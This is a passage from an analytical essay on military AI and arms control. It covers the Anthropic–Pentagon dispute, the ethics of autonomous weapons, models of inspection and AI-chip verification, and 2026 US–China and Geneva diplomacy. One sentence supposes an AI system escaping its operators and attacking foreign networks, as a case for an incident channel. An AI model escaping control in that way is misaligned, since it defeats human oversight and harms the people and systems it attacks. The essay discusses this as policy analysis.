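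Anthropic came into conflict with the government over its limits on military use. It did not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and it refused to remove these limits after Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". American law doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, so the new wording would have allowed them. According to Townhall (2026), Anthropic thought the technology was not reliable enough for such weapons.

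In February and March the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic. It ended a $200 million contract and tried to label the company a supply chain risk, but a federal judge blocked the label in March. A senior defence official told Reuters, according to the radio station WCBM, that overly strict limits in AI contracts could "threaten military missions" and that the Pentagon needed flexibility to keep up with China and Russia.

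By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight leading AI companies, possibly including Anthropic, to use their products on classified networks.

One company's refusal does little to restrain a government that can buy a similar product elsewhere. Trump's June memorandum went further by telling agencies to ensure that no company could disable or block the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on. It also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

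A refusal matters more when the product has no good substitute. In mid-July the Air Force warned many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing Pentagon business. Within a month it told them they could disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Meanwhile, the National Security Agency kept using Anthropic's Mythos model to find weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems and was testing whether the model could break into foreign networks. A former official said giving up Mythos would have been "unilateral disarmament".

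Officials used fear of China to argue against Anthropic's restrictions, but the same fear made them reluctant to give up Anthropic's best model. The dispute was mainly about whether the company or the government decides how the armed forces use a product. Domestic politics and the Pentagon's power as a customer explain it better than any step China took.

### Whether autonomy crosses an ethical line

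The argument that rivals push each other into acting unethically assumes that using autonomous weapons is wrong. The American government disputes this. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that automated targeting can let weapons strike military objectives "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". The roboticist Ronald Arkin also argues that a machine feels no fear or anger, and can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. On this view, an army that could spare civilians by using autonomous weapons might be wrong not to use them.

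The claim about accuracy depends heavily on where an army uses the weapon. Suppose a drone distinguishes tanks from civilian lorries correctly 98% of the time and attacks everything it identifies as a tank. On a battlefield with 50 tanks and 50 lorries, it would attack 49 tanks and one lorry. Near a city with 10 tanks and 990 lorries, it would attack about 10 tanks and 20 lorries, so about two-thirds of its targets would be civilian, compared with one in 50 on the battlefield. Limiting where the drone flies can therefore protect civilians more than slightly improving its accuracy.

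Accurate weapons still hit the wrong target if the information behind them is wrong. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a Guardian account, by a writer named Baker, of a strike on a school in Iran during the 2026 war. Baker wrote that Maven, by then a system for evaluating targets, had relied on old data. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. Baker blamed people who had failed to update a database and others who had "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

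Maven isn't an autonomous weapon under the directive, because people approve the strikes. But approval can become a formality. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the system supported attacks on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. If a proper check took half an hour, ten or eleven teams would have had to work around the clock to keep up. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Otherwise an army could have a person approve every decision without exercising most of the judgment that approval was meant to ensure.

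Others object to autonomous weapons however accurate they are. Christof Heyns, then a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over a person, because it can't understand what it means to take a life. It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a machine's mistakes. If a drone attacks a wedding because of a fault nobody foresaw, its commander, operator and programmer may each have acted reasonably, and a court might find nobody to punish.

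Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a landmine also kills without anyone choosing the victim. Most governments have banned landmines designed to kill people, partly for that reason, so the comparison also supports opponents of autonomous weapons. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the ban.

If autonomy is wrong in itself, the few drones in Ukraine that choose their own targets have already broken the limit, and more may follow. If it is wrong only while the machines are unreliable, as Anthropic's objection implies, the limit could lapse as the technology improves, even if no rival breaks it first. An arms race could still lead governments to judge the machines ready too early. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut funding for its independent weapons-testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, just as the Senate committee wants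 that office to check autonomous weapons.

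## Whether an agreement to hold back can be made and kept

Even if two governments would both rather hold back, each needs a way to know that the other is doing so. They could let in inspectors, but rivals have seldom agreed to this. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why, because a state with nothing to hide could prove it by admitting inspectors. But inspectors who can catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own country win a war.

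### The inspection problem

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and the other watches it. The watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state won't try it. But it must not learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to start arming itself. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first requirement is

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapon, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the most the other state can offer for compliance, which the cheater loses if it succeeds or gets caught.

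Suppose that λ is 10%, *S* is 20, *G* is 60 and *k* is 1. Cheating is then worth 5 on average, and the watcher has to catch only 17% of attempts to deter it. If the weapon were worth 150 instead of 60, the watcher would have to catch 67%. Suppose also that inspections able to catch more than half of attempts would reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile. The two states could then agree to limit the weapon worth 60, but not the one worth 150.

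This would make an agreement on AI harder to keep if a lead would be decisive, because *G* would be very large. But a shared fear of losing control of AI would make the agreement more valuable. If that raised *S* from 20 to 60, the watcher would need to catch only 15% of attempts, even with the more tempting weapon.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States could also have helped it kill him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

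Between the world wars, governments limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or aircraft. Wider limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed these partly because they would have revealed what the minister in charge of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few weapons it had.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that check compliance without exposing other military secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. The United States devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

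*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) gives a more basic reason for pessimism, which is that China and Russia want to overturn the existing order and so don't share the American interest in stability. The 1987 treaty shows that rivals with opposed aims can sometimes agree, and an analysis in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. But Trachtenberg is right that inspection is not enough. Japan left the naval treaty of 1922 when its aims changed, even though everyone could see whether it was complying.

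### What inspectors could check

Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 military technologies in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They found that states almost never agree to limit a technology that looks the same in military and civilian use and is also spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. They call this combination the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it, because inspections able to tell military AI from civilian AI would expose too many other secrets.

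This argument is convincing for the software in a drone, since an update could remove the pilot's role overnight. An inspector who read the code might also learn how to jam or deceive the drone. Large-scale training of AI models is more like building battleships, because it needs big buildings full of rare chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well outsiders could track AI chips. New chips are the easiest to follow, because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced ones, three companies make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Existing chips are harder to follow. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for after a fuller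 search.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs cooling equipment that is unusual on a building of its size. One automated classifier found every such site in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container. A government trying to hide a site might conceal even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

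How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 of them would take about three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the strictest training limit among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare. They would take nearly eight years to reach 10²⁷, the loosest. A loose limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but better training methods would gradually let developers train more dangerous models without exceeding it.

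*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, proposes the strictest limit. Companies could keep running existing models, but inspectors could restrict the connections between chips to make large-scale training harder to disguise. Sites that matter to national security would be treated differently, which might make the treaty acceptable to generals but would also create an obvious place to cheat.

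Inspectors also have to find out what the chips in a known data centre are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- power meters and other sensors, combined with rerunning part of the declared work on trusted computers
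- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary spying

Ideally, the technical methods would work like the missile sensor, answering a narrow question without exposing the model or its code. But engineers have yet to build or properly test many of them, and Baker and his co-authors expect that governments could get around them unless much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

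Simpler checks could begin quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors could start counting chips in known data centres within a year and jointly monitoring the entrances within two. These checks would not cover models that already exist. A trained model is a file that fits on a few ordinary disks, so a government could secretly keep a copy of one it had promised to delete.

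*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* proposes using computing power as a measure for military AI too, on the hypothesis that it tracks risk more closely there than in AI generally. That hypothesis seems doubtful for drones, which run on small chips and are dangerous mainly because of their number and what they carry.

### How long a pause could last

Even if inspectors could do all this, a pause would become harder to keep over time, because computing power would continue to grow while nobody was using it to train better models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example in which computing power doubles every six months and the weaker country starts six months behind. If that country cheated at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waited two years to cheat, it would have 16 times as much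 computing power and would need less than six months.

The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so deterring a breakout takes more monitoring. Eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth, which happens after 18.9 months in Gan's example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040.

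These dates come from assumed values, so only the direction in which they shift is informative. Gan's example is too hopeful because it includes the expense of monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring might expose. An agreement could also cap chip production, which Koopmanschap and Barten think is feasible while so few factories can make the chips. A cap would delay these dates or keep them from ever arriving.

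### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed on much less than a pause. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement included no way to verify compliance, and the United States had already adopted this policy in 2022. Still, it named a specific decision that machines should not make, and both countries would be in danger if either broke the rule.

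Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade talks before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the summit, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports the channel and the dialogue, so the evidence for those two plans comes from both countries.

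A channel like this could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI system escaped its operators and began attacking foreign networks, its owner would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). A week later it was unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had taken place.

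Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed people should be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). He first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower promise that would hardly cover a drone attack on a single tank.

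The word "involved" is also vague. The Pentagon's directive already calls for some human judgment in the use of weapons, so the United States could keep this promise without changing anything. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese account, a Xinhua report carried by China Military as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), led with Xi's hopes for "strategic stability" between the two countries rather than military AI. Xi did call for cooperation on AI safety that day, while Trump rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Each position suits the country that holds it, since global rules would probably disadvantage the leader more than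 the country behind.

### Chips as a bargaining matter

On the Monday before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. The Nvidia H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, but reports no settlement of the chip dispute.

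Washington could in principle offer chips in return for inspections. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it could sell more of them and still prevent the uses it fears. Bessent, however, said that competition had nothing to do with the understanding on human involvement.

The offer may also be losing value. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, Washington will have less to offer, and inspectors will no longer be able to track most new chips by monitoring a few companies in friendly countries. Export controls may therefore slow China now but make a later agreement harder to verify.

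Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They are expected to talk mainly about tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods and the future of a trade truce. Chips or AI could come up, but neither government seems to have promised an agreement on them.

### The Geneva conference

While Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, diplomats in Geneva were arguing over autonomous weapons. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers, met there from 16 to 21 November. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The account in Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, comes from a supporter of a treaty but follows the changes in the text closely:

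- **Monday:** Russia blocked the agenda, which threw the conference into disarray.
- **Early in the week:** A clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted one within a year.
- **Thursday evening:** All the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate".
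- **Friday afternoon:** A new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
- **Saturday, about 2 a.m.:** The draft now said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".
- **Saturday, 3:30 a.m.:** "Negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

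Under the final text, a group of government experts is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it is binding. According to Jurist, Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted it.

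As Russia and the United States reasonably point out, the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, whatever weapon an army uses. But those laws do not clearly state how much a person must decide before a machine attacks, the question most governments wanted to settle.

China's position is less clear. Løvold and Jurist both name Russia and the United States as opponents. They don't list China, but they don't report that it backed a binding treaty either. The ban on use that China supported in 2018 would have covered few real weapons. Under a consensus rule, a government that quietly dislikes a treaty can also let others block it and take the blame, so China's absence from the list of objectors is weak evidence of what it wants.

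### First steps or empty gestures

The Chinese and American understandings can be read as the opening moves of a trust game. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials could make stability outlast the leaders' friendship.

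The other reading is that both governments promised only what they already meant to do. A government that planned to race would make the same promises, because it too would like its rival to relax. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing will race. If Beijing would make a certain promise whatever its plans, the promise leaves Washington's estimate at 50%. Now suppose Beijing makes a sacrifice that it would make 80% of the time if it meant to hold back and only 20% of the time if it meant to race. The estimate falls to 20%. In the earlier example, where a state should race only if its rival was more than 33% likely to, only the sacrifice would change Washington's decision.

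The understanding on military AI looks like a gesture by this test. It requires neither side to give anything up, outsiders cannot see whether a person took part in a decision, and the United States helped block binding rules on the same subject within days. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that where limits on AI itself cannot be checked, governments should agree on behaviour and judge each other by its effects. That could work for a promise not to attack hospitals or power stations, but it works poorly for a promise of human involvement, because a strike looks the same from the outside whether or not a person approved it.

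The incident channel is more promising because a government that used it to report a serious failure of its own AI would be admitting a weakness to its main rival. A government that only wanted to lull the other side would be less likely to do that. Letting the other country's inspectors count the chips in one commercial data centre would also be a concession, though far less intrusive than the inspections both sides accepted in the 1987 missile treaty.
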